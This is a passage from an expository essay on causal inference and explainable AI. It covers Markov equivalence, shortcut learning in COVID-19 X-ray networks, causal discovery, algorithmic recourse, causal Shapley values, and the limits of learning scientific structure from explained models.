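| P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(X = 1 \| do(Y = 1)) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
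| Best prediction of a good mood, walk / no walk | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |

The best predictor is the same function in every column, so the explanations computed from it are the same too. Changing the entry from "no walk" to "walk" raises the prediction by 60 percentage points. A feature attribution gives a walk a score of 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and the average prediction of 0.5. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model would have predicted a bad mood if the employee hadn't walked. All of these describe the model correctly. But real walks raise the chance of a good mood by 60 points in one column and don't change it in the other two, so a company that made walks compulsory because of these explanations might not improve its employees' moods.

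Collecting more entries wouldn't help. A million of them would give a more precise estimate of 0.8, but all three SCMs imply exactly 0.8.

### Markov equivalence and the causal hierarchy theorem

Recording more variables sometimes narrows the range of possible causal structures. Suppose X and Y are associated, but the association disappears once we hold a third variable Z fixed. This could happen because X affects Z and Z affects Y (X → Z → Y), because the chain runs the other way (X ← Z ← Y), or because Z causes both (X ← Z → Y). These three graphs are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same independences, so we cannot distinguish them by testing for independence.

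In a *collider*, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent at first but become associated once we hold Z fixed. For example, a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated in general, but among cars that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. None of the other three graphs produces this pattern, so it is evidence about the direction of the arrows.

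Markov equivalent graphs can imply different results for the same intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs two causal chains, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, that produce identical data. Suppose X and Z differ 10 percent of the time, and Z and Y differ 20 percent of the time. If the chain starts at X, forcing X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If it starts at Y, forcing X has no effect on Y, and the probability that Y equals 1 stays at 0.5.

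They also prove a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For almost all SCMs with a given set of observed variables, the associations don't determine the effects of every intervention, and the effects of interventions don't determine every counterfactual. "Almost all" means that an SCM picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, has zero probability of being an exception.

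Between associations and interventions there are no exceptions at all. Whatever the true SCM is, another one produces the same associations but gives a different answer about some intervention. If the variables are associated, we can replace the arrows between them with a single hidden factor that produces the same associations, like the sunshine. If they aren't associated, we can add an effect that the data conceal. One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples does this with four equally large groups of patients:

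| | Takes the drug? | Recovers with the drug? | Recovers without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Group 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Group 3 | yes | no | no |
| Group 4 | no | yes | no |

Half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. But giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75 percent, because group 4 would then get it. Knowing who took the drug would not help predict recovery in these patients, so a model trained on them could leave it out. An explanation that gave the drug a score of zero would then be faithful to the model but badly misleading about the drug's effect.

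An association can even have the opposite sign to the causal effect. In another example, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a treatment than among those who did not, because doctors had chosen well which patients to treat. Giving the treatment to everyone would lower survival by 15 points compared with giving it to no one.

The theorem shows that causal inference from observations needs some assumptions about the SCM in addition to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out such inference. It also doesn't prevent a developer from explaining a trained model's prediction, because the developer has the model's equations.

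### When a model relies on the wrong cue

A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a convenient cue that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't part of the relation its developers intended it to learn. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), such a model fails when the cue is absent, reversed, or no longer associated with the outcome in the place where the model is used. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as possible sources of shortcuts in medical images.

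Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on confounding factors rather than on signs of disease. They attribute this to how developers assembled the training images, an approach they consider almost ideal for producing shortcuts. For instance, if most of the positive images came from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, anything that identified the hospital would predict the disease.

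*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that three such networks were more than 86 percent accurate, with AUCs above 0.93, on test images from the same collection as their training images, but performed much worse on images from elsewhere. (The AUC is the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Heat maps of what had influenced the networks often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) describes a similar drop in two networks that had been about 93 percent accurate on their developers' own data. By comparison, the performance of earlier networks for detecting pneumonia had dropped by only 3.6 to 5.2 percent when other institutions used them.

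A drop like this doesn't by itself show that a shortcut is responsible, since hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label images. A controlled experiment in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) avoids that problem by planting shortcuts in training images. Accuracy fell from about 87 to 42 percent on everyday photographs and from about 93 to 33 percent on chest X-rays, where guessing among three classes would also give 33 percent.

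DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a system on outside data isn't enough to establish that it relies on signs of the disease rather than a shortcut. The same shortcut might work at a second hospital, for example if both hospitals use a portable scanner for their sickest patients.

Finding a cue inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment by Zhang (2026) on a model for microscope images of tissue. The hospital an image came from could be predicted from the model's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.948. Zhang filtered out most of this information, which reduced that AUC to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Accurate diagnosis therefore hardly needed the hospital information, but this doesn't show whether the original classifier was using it. To find out,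 one has to change the suspected cue, keep the medical content the same and see whether the prediction changes, as in the test of painting out the spider's legs.

A shortcut has the same structure as the example of walks on sunny days. The hospital determines whether an image has the cue, such as a printed label, and is also linked to how many patients are ill. With the numbers from the walking example, a network that uses only the label classifies about 80 percent of the training images correctly. If a new hospital prints the label on every image and half its patients are ill, the network classifies everyone as ill and is right half the time.

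But a network that relies on real signs of disease isn't using causes of the outcome either. Hazy patches are an *effect* of the infection, just as walks can be an effect of a good mood, and editing them out of an X-ray would not cure the patient. They are a better basis for a diagnosis than shortcuts because the infection affects lungs in much the same way wherever the patient is. Removing shortcuts therefore makes a model more reliable in new places, but it doesn't make the model's features causes of the outcome.

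### Equally accurate models with different explanations

As shown above, one predictor can fit several causal processes. One process can also give rise to several equally good predictors. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Two yes-or-no features, A and B, might each match the outcome Y for 80 percent of people, with mismatches that occur independently. If one model always predicts the value of A and another always predicts the value of B, both are right 80 percent of the time, but their predictions differ for the 32 percent of people for whom exactly one feature matches Y (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

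Using both features doesn't improve accuracy. Both are right in 64 percent of cases. They disagree in another 32 percent, where each is equally likely to be right, so any rule for breaking the tie is right in half of those cases. The total is 64 + 16 = 80 percent, the same as for either feature alone, so accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer one model to another.

If A and B are both 1, the interventional Shapley scores are 0.5 for A and 0 for B in the model that copies A, and the reverse in the model that copies B. Each explanation is faithful to its model. However, A may cause Y, which causes B (A → Y → B), or the reverse (B → Y → A). These chains are Markov equivalent, so they fit the data equally well. If A → Y → B is correct, a developer who trained the model that copies A would be relying on a real cause, but only by luck.

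In large networks, the random numbers at the start of training can alone change the explanation. In its experiment with planted shortcuts, *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* compares heat maps from SmoothGrad, a method that shows which pixels a prediction is most sensitive to. The maps of two networks trained in the same way on clean images were 7.5 apart on the paper's distance measure. The maps of a network trained on images with one of the planted shortcuts were 15.9 from the same baseline. So retraining alone produced a difference nearly half as large as the one produced by a shortcut that cut accuracy from 87 to 40 percent. Someone who had only two differing heat maps would need to know how much such maps normally vary before concluding that anything was wrong.

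### Prior knowledge and experiments

Wang and colleagues describe causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to analyse associations. Lipton similarly says that inferring causes depends heavily on prior knowledge. Sometimes a simple fact, such as the order of events, is enough to rule out a possible cause. If everyone walks at noon and reports their mood at five o'clock, the mood they report can't have caused the walk, though a mood that began in the morning might have caused both.

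Knowing the confounder can be enough to calculate an effect without intervening. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, X comes before Y, and we have recorded all three, then:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over the values of Z. For the barometer, it gives the correct 18 percent chance of a storm when someone forces the needle down. This works because the barometer sometimes misreads, so the data include days with a low needle and high pressure. The sum wouldn't work for the walks, even if the company recorded the weather, because nobody walks on dull days and no record shows how they would feel if they did. The asthma data have the same gap, since every patient with asthma received intensive care.

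Prior knowledge may be wrong. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) mentions ways to check causal graphs and to limit the damage when some of their assumptions fail, but concludes that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly right.

Experiments need fewer assumptions. The company could flip a coin to decide which employees walk. About 80 out of 100 walkers would then be in a good mood if walking improves mood, and about 50 if it doesn't. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 10, so 100 walkers would be enough to tell the two cases apart. If the result is about 50, the company needs a second experiment, one that changes employees' moods, to choose between the other two SCMs. Rerunning the trained model with a different input can't replace these experiments, because it doesn't change whether any employee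 walks or how they feel.

Experiments cost money and may be unethical or impossible. Researchers cannot, for example, randomly assign people to have asthma. Experiments also leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a drug trial in which half of the patients in each group recover and half die. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether the drug killed a patient who took it and died.

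### Causal discovery

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data. Karimi wants researchers in explainable AI to concentrate on this, along with finding the right concepts for the graph. One family of algorithms tests which variables are independent of which others. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, describe two of these, called PC and FCI. In outline, they work like this:

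1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, or become independent once some of the others are fixed.
3. Look for colliders, and point the arrows in each one towards the common effect.
4. Direct further links where the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

For A, Y and B above, the algorithm removes the link between A and B because they become independent once Y is fixed. It finds no collider, so it returns A — Y — B without arrows. For walks and moods alone, it returns a single link with no direction. The output represents a class of Markov equivalent graphs, and it includes an arrow only where every graph in the class has the same arrow.

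Even this requires assumptions:

- The *causal Markov condition* states that, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects.
- *Faithfulness* means that there are no independences other than those the graph implies, so no effect is cancelled out by coincidence.
- *Causal sufficiency* means that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables.

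The drug that would help only the people who don't take it violates faithfulness. Taking the drug is independent of recovery in the data, so the algorithm would remove the link even though the drug works. Salgado and colleagues note that exact cancellations have probability zero in theory, but approximate ones may occur in small datasets. The unrecorded sunshine violates sufficiency, which PC requires. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more of the graph undecided.

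Other methods can sometimes work out which of just two variables causes the other by assuming a form for the equations. One of them, LiNGAM, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. If the equation is fitted in the wrong direction, the leftover noise will normally depend on the supposed cause. LiNGAM therefore gives a more definite answer, provided its assumption about the noise is true.

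Small samples make all of this harder. *GENESIS* (Thorat, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that purely statistical methods then lack the power to settle ambiguous links. Some researchers ask a language model to fill the gaps, but it may then be unclear how much its suggestions influenced each arrow in the causal graph. The paper proposes a method that uses domain knowledge only where the statistics are insufficient, and that builds the graph through separate decisions a person can inspect. This is sensible because a language model's suggestions are a form of prior knowledge, and users should know which arrows rest on them.

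### Advice for a rejected applicant

*Algorithmic recourse* means telling people what they can do to reverse a model's decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation is a poor guide to what to do because it treats the features as if changing one never affected another.

In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to at least 225,000 dollars. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, which gives a score of 200,000. The usual explanations would tell her that she needs a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30 percent of their salary:

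savings = 0.3 × salary + U

For this applicant, U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500 (abduction). If she raises her salary to 85,000 (action), her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 (prediction). Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and she gets the loan. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to her score, so she needs a rise of 10,000 instead of 25,000.

The calculation is correct if the equation is. But salaries and savings might go together only because people from wealthy families have more of both. A higher salary would then leave her savings where they are:

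| Advice | Score if salary raises savings | Score if family wealth raises both |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 85,000 | 225,000, approved | 210,000, rejected |
| Earn 100,000 | 262,500, approved | 225,000, approved |
| Save 30,000 | 225,000, approved | 225,000, approved |

Data on applicants can't establish which column is right without further assumptions. The advice that ignores causes requires more than necessary if salary raises savings, but the causal advice fails if it doesn't. Ignoring causes can also be risky. The applicant who paid for a course to raise her income and then missed three payments would have been better off with advice based on a causal model. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation produces exactly the features it describes only if the changed features have no effect on the others.

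They also tried their method on a German dataset of loan customers. For one 32-year-old man, the standard method recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less. According to a cost formula, the standard recommendations for 50 people were on average 39 percent more costly with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. No customer tested the advice. The researchers estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same kind of observational data, so the advantage depends on their graph being right.

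Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known and consider this the main limitation of their approach. They reply that the usual methods also make causal assumptions but don't state them. Those methods assume either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold the others fixed without effort. This reply is fair, and it gives a reason to tell applicants what the advice assumes.

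### Shapley values that use a causal graph

For the same applicant, the interventional Shapley value described earlier changes only the values entered into the program and ignores how the real features affect one another. A *causal* Shapley value instead sets the real features and lets their effects follow the causal graph, so v(T) becomes the expected output after an intervention on the features in T.

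In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulate, salaries average 100,000 and savings 30,000, so the average score is 250,000. The applicant's 200,000 leaves a difference of −50,000 to divide. In thousands, if salary raises savings:

- v(∅) = 250
- v({salary}) = 75 + 5 × 22.5 = 187.5, because people who earn 75 save 22.5 on average
- v({savings}) = 100 + 5 × 25 = 225, because changing someone's savings doesn't change their salary
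- v({salary, savings}) = 200

Averaging over the two orders gives salary ½(−62.5) + ½(−25) = −43.75 and savings ½(−25) + ½(12.5) = −6.25.

| Score, in thousands | Changing entries only | Salary raises savings | Family wealth raises both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | −25 | −43.75 | −25 |
| Savings | −25 | −6.25 | −25 |

The program, the applicant and the data stay the same and only the graph changes the scores, so an error in the graph becomes an error in the explanation. The causal scores measure how the applicant's real salary contributed to her score, including through her savings. An auditor who wants to know how the program itself uses the two entries needs the −25 for each instead.

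### Explanations from discovered graphs

Since nobody has the true causal graph, Salgado and colleagues infer one from data and derive explanations from it. In the earlier *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), they object that methods such as SHAP capture associations without showing the direction of causation. This objection is right about the real-world outcome but wrong about the model's prediction, because SHAP's software changes the inputs and measures how the output changes.

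The method divides each feature into ranges, such as passengers younger than six and a half, and runs FCI twice with slightly different encodings. It keeps the arrows that neither run contradicts. Each range then becomes an argument that supports or attacks other arguments, depending on whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. Finally, it looks for sets of arguments that don't conflict, can defend against outside attacks, and accept or reject as many arguments as possible.

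For 891 passengers on the *Titanic*, one set of input values links being male, third class and a low fare to death, and another links being female, first class and a higher fare to survival. For 768 women in a diabetes dataset, high glucose, high body mass index and older age are associated with a diagnosis. The sets aren't always informative. Being younger than six and a half appears in both the *Titanic* set for death and the one for survival.

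The method assumes one of the most important causal directions instead of discovering it. Salgado and colleagues allow no arrows out of the outcome, on the grounds that outcomes don't influence predictors in observational data. That is reasonable for the *Titanic*, since drowning can't change anyone's sex or ticket, but doubtful for diabetes, which can raise a patient's glucose before anyone diagnoses it. In the walking example, the rule would exclude "a good mood leads to walks" without any evidence.

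One argument for the method is that its results resemble those of SHAP and a decision tree. This shows that it picks out features that are useful for prediction. But SHAP and the decision tree would give the same results whether walking improved mood or sunshine caused both walking and better mood, so agreement with them can't confirm that the method's causal arrows are right.

Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that their observational datasets are small and that unrecorded factors such as wealth, diet and exercise may confound the results. They also ran no experiments and had no true causal graph to check their results against. They therefore describe their explanations as plausible hypotheses rather than confirmed causal accounts.

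Even with a perfect graph, the published algorithm would not explain a particular model, because it analyses whether passengers actually survived and uses no trained model's predictions. Two models trained on the passenger list would therefore receive the same explanation even if one relied on sex and the other on fares. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the explanations match a model's behaviour.

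## From explaining a model to explaining a phenomenon in science

Scientists also use explanations of models to learn about nature. They train a model to predict crop yields or seasonal rainfall, work out which features it relies on, and draw conclusions about crops or rain. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that these researchers know they are only describing a model but often imply that their findings also hold in the world.

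Using a model to learn about a phenomenon differs from auditing it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against what she already knows, as doctors did when they noticed that a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn something new from it, so she may not notice if it is wrong.

### Why a good model and a good explanation aren't enough

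Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would not show how the phenomenon works. They write the scientist's route as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes, h* is the trained model and g* is the explanation. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. The argument has four steps:

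1. *Reliability* concerns the link between the model and the phenomenon. To check it, we compare the model's predictions with what actually happened. A good match gives us reason to believe its next prediction.
2. Faithfulness concerns the link between the explanation and the model. To check it, we compare the explanation with what the model computes.
3. The scientist wants to know the *structure* of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.
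4. Neither check uses any information about that structure, so making the checks stricter doesn't reveal it.

The two adding programs described earlier show how this can happen. Suppose nature works like program B, which adds y and z first, and a trained model works like program A, which adds x and y first. If we ignore the storage limit, the model predicts every total correctly. "It adds x and y, then z" is a faithful explanation of the model but a false account of nature.

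Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists such as Durán that a model's good record can justify believing its predictions. They object only to using that record to justify claims about the phenomenon's structure. A circuit-level explanation can't justify those claims either, because it only describes the network in more detail.

### Markers, posture and a perfect model

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, starting with the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied. Heat maps showed that these networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels on an X-ray that show left and right. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the heat maps were accurate about the networks.

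The networks used the markers as a shortcut, and they lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heat maps had highlighted markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, so people had to know some radiology and where the images came from to see that only the cloudy areas were signs of illness.

In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose that radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture will make the same predictions as one that relies on lung damage, however many hospitals we test. We could tell the two models apart using a sick patient who was positioned like a healthy one, but we have assumed there are none. Researchers would have to edit an image to create such a case, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Both options require prior knowledge of the disease or of hospital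 practice.

Explanations are more useful in this case than Oh and Jin's argument might suggest. The two models are equally accurate, but faithful explanations would show that one relies on posture and the other on lungs. A radiologist who read both explanations would know which model to distrust. Her knowledge comes from outside the chain, as Oh and Jin say, but without the explanations she would have no reason to apply it.

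The last case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on no spurious feature. Two such models could both pass every check and still have different internal structures, only one of which matches nature. A scientist who happened to have the matching model would believe something true about nature, but with the other model she would have had equally good evidence for a false belief. Oh and Jin conclude that she was lucky and doesn't *know* the structure.

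This is convincing for mechanisms but less so for causes in Woodward's sense, because it matters what "every input" includes. If the model also gave the right outcome whenever someone intervened on the real features, it would give us the relation between those features and the outcome, whatever its internal steps. Ordinary reliability tests don't establish this, since they usually compare predictions with records of what happened without an intervention. A model that passed a test with interventions could still have internal steps that differ from the real mechanism, as program A's differ from nature's in the adding example.

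One could instead allow only models that share the phenomenon's known causal structure. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe the phenomenon too. Oh and Jin reply that the developer supplied this structure, so it wasn't discovered by explaining the model. They add that the structure constrains the model only down to some level of detail. It can force a network to base its diagnosis on lung damage instead of posture, but the network's finer steps may still resemble nothing in the body. They are right, but we can still learn from such a model how large each effect is, because the model can estimate this from data and a causal graph doesn't include it.

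### How something could happen and how it does happen

A *how-possibly* explanation identifies something that could produce a phenomenon, while a *how-actually* explanation identifies what does produce it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this continues until no coin has to move.

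In Schelling's model, the board ends up segregated even though each coin needs only 30 percent of its neighbours to be of its own kind. So individual preferences *could* segregate a city without institutional racism. The model doesn't show that they did so anywhere. Many years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences are a cause of segregation in real cities.

Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*. She argues that link uncertainty, more than opacity, limits what we can understand with a model. Nobody needs to know which programming language someone used for Schelling's model, or whether they used a computer at all, to learn about segregation from it. She then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

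| What the network predicts | From what | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mole is a melanoma | Photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer |
| Future diseases (*Deep Patient*) | Medical records | Partial, because the network may track doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation | Photographs from dating sites | Weak, because the network may track grooming and styles of photograph |

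The Deep Patient network performed poorly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested gives little information about that patient. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered.

The third network, given five photographs of each person, could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 percent of the time and a lesbian from a straight woman 83 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. But the network may have relied on how people groom themselves or pose for a dating profile, which hormones before birth don't determine.

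The comparison shows that both evidence about the world and opacity matter. Someone had to find out roughly what the third network relies on to learn that it uses grooming. Sullivan accepts that scientists need such rough knowledge, which she thinks saliency maps can provide, but she claims that scientists can do without the details.

Oh and Jin apply the same distinction to their chain. They reject a *strong reading*, on which the chain supports how-actually claims, so that if the model relies on X, then X is part of how the phenomenon works. They accept a *weak reading*, on which X is only a candidate, or part of a how-possibly explanation. But the model might rely on X because of an accident in its training data, so they add that X deserves to be taken seriously only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or can be tested on the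 phenomenon.

The last of these options makes the condition fairly easy to meet, because researchers can test many features that have no other support. Oh and Jin do not say what counts as good corroboration. Sullivan says it depends on the standards of the field, and for Deep Patient she suggests clinical trials, studies that follow patients over time, or further statistical models. She also thinks the network itself helps to explain the disease once this evidence exists.

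### What a model can tell us about the process behind its data

Freiesleben and colleagues ask which questions about the world an explained model *can* answer. Their example is a researcher called Laura, who studies how school students' maths grades are related to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She first fits a simple model:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

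Each number has a meaning. A student with an average Portuguese grade of 12.55 should get about 10.46 in maths, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points. A neural network that uses all the recorded features predicts better, reducing the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore get information from the network as a whole, in five steps:

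1. Write the question as a formula. Laura wants E[Y | Xₚ], the expected maths grade Y for each Portuguese grade Xₚ.
2. Check whether the *optimal predictor*, the best possible model with these features, could answer it, given some knowledge of how the features are distributed. It could, because she can average its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade.
3. Define a calculation that gives the right answer for the optimal predictor and nearly the right answer for any model close to it.
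4. Apply this calculation to the trained network and the available data.
5. Estimate the error due to the imperfect network and the limited data.

Laura's answer is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but much less certain outside that range, where she has data on few students. Her error estimate also assumes that the training method would produce the optimal predictor on average, an assumption nobody can test.

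So we can use a network to learn about the world, and not only about the network itself, without making any causal assumptions. But we learn only about associations, and Laura can't tell from these whether tutoring students in Portuguese would raise their maths grades.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three situations in which an explained model can also help answer causal questions. In the first, the features cause the outcome but not one another. In the second, developers train the model on data that include interventions, so that it learns to predict accurately when people intervene. In the third, the model's inputs include everything needed to remove confounding.

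The barometer shows how the third situation works. Suppose a model predicts storms from the needle and the air pressure together, and has correctly learned that storms break on 70 percent of low-pressure days and 5 percent of others. We can average its predictions in two ways:

| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Average over days that had this reading | 58.7% | 5.8% |
| Average over all days, with the needle entry set to this reading | 18% | 18% |

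The upper row gives the association. The lower row is the model's *partial dependence* on the needle, and it correctly shows that moving the needle has no effect on storms. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that partial dependence matches the adjustment formula, which gave the same 18 percent in the previous section.

This works because air pressure is the only confounder and the model takes it as an input. If nobody had recorded the pressure, both rows would show 58.7 and 5.8 percent, and no explanation of the model would reveal the mistake. The causal conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about the weather, as we would expect from Oh and Jin's argument.

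### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Scientists usually don't know the true structure of what they study, so they can't check whether a model has found it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose a phenomenon whose structure is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around a sun, with randomly chosen masses, positions and speeds. They recorded the positions at regular intervals, in sequences of 1,000 observations, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

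To test whether the network had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further on a small set of examples labelled with the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network that already used this law should need only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

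The network predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law those predictions followed. The result looked nothing like Newton's law, and different subsets of the data gave different laws.

They also developed a more general test, which measures a network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways rather than others. In the board game Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, or *state*. The researchers label every state 0 or 1 at random, show the network a few labelled sequences, and have it predict the labels of others. After many repetitions with new labels, they calculate two numbers:

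- R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
- D-IB = P(different predictions | different states)

A network that identified every state and learned its label would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels differ half the time. The test needs both scores because a network that always gave the same answer would also score 1 on R-IB, but 0 on D-IB. The networks trained on Othello had only a weak bias towards the true states. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, and different positions can have the same legal moves.

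For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an ideal learner that knew the true state of each solar system. The network generalised very differently from the ideal learner. They conclude that it had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law. If so, a faithful explanation of its orbit predictions would describe those rules and wouldn't mention gravity.

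One objection is that further training changes a network, so the original might have used something like Newton's law for orbits but failed to transfer it to the new task. Vafa and colleagues prefer to test behaviour because researchers can often read several descriptions of a state from a network's internal numbers without knowing which one the network uses. That is a good reason not to rely on reading the numbers alone, but intervening on the network's activations while it predicts orbits could test the objection more directly.

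Even so, the experiment shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence of a law. Kepler's ellipses had already shown this, since they predicted planets' positions very well without any account of the force involved.

### Finding and testing a class of antibiotics

An explanation of a model can still contribute to a discovery if someone tests the hypothesis it suggests. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes that only a few antibiotics from new classes have appeared in the past 40 years. It describes how Wong and colleagues looked for a new class by explaining a *graph neural network*, which can represent a molecule as atoms and the bonds between them.

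*Addressing antimicrobial resistance* summarises the design of a study by Wong and colleagues. They trained networks on data about how well 39,312 compounds worked as antibiotics and how toxic they were to human cells, then used the networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds. They also identified the chemical substructures that the networks associated with antibiotic activity. They then tested the most promising compounds in the laboratory, with successful results.

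The review takes this success to demonstrate that such models are both explainable and useful for predicting structures. But testing a compound mainly tests the network's prediction. If the compound stops bacteria from growing, the prediction was right, and we have learned something about bacteria that we could not have established by examining the network. The explanation includes a further claim, that a particular part of the molecule is responsible.

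Suppose every active compound in the training data had both a certain ring of atoms and a chlorine atom. A network could rely on the ring even if only the chlorine mattered, and its predictions for other compounds with both would still be right. To find out which mattered, chemists would have to make and test one version of a compound without the ring and another without the chlorine. If only the version without the ring stopped working, they would know the ring was necessary, but they would need different experiments to learn what it does to a bacterium.

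The training data on antibiotic activity came from experiments in which people added a compound to bacteria, which makes it much easier to attribute an effect to its cause than with hospital records. It is still uncertain which part of the compound is responsible, because substructures occur together in molecules just as features do in patients.

Finding a drug doesn't always require an explanation. The same review describes researchers who tested 7,500 molecules against *A. baumannii*, a highly drug-resistant bacterium, and trained a network on the results. The network's predictions led them to the compound abaucin. An explanation can add a reason to try other compounds with the same substructure, including some that nobody has made yet. The network doesn't need to work like a bacterium for this purpose, because laboratory tests will show which suggestions were good.

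### Simple equations and existing knowledge

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners*, are more hopeful than Oh and Jin. They argue that explainable AI combined with causal reasoning can extract causal mechanisms from trained models. One of their main strategies is to look for the simplest description that fits. For example, a network called an autoencoder can compress a video of a swinging pendulum into two numbers, its angle and how fast that angle is changing. A method called SINDy can then look for an equation of motion with as few terms as possible.

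The orbit experiment shows how this strategy can fail. Symbolic regression found formulas for the forces the transformer predicted, but they described the transformer's mistakes rather than gravity. A simple formula helps only if the numbers it is fitted to are accurate. SINDy can also start from known physics, such as the conservation of energy. This makes its equations more credible, but the physics is an assumption from outside the model.

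One of their examples includes the kind of test needed to support the argument. Researchers used SHAP to find the structures in a turbulent flow that most influenced a network's output, then trained a controller to act on those structures, which controlled the flow very effectively. If the structures had influenced only the network's output, acting on them would probably have achieved little, so the controller's success is evidence about the flow that the SHAP scores couldn't provide. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explainability "can be illusory" and call for rigorous validation.

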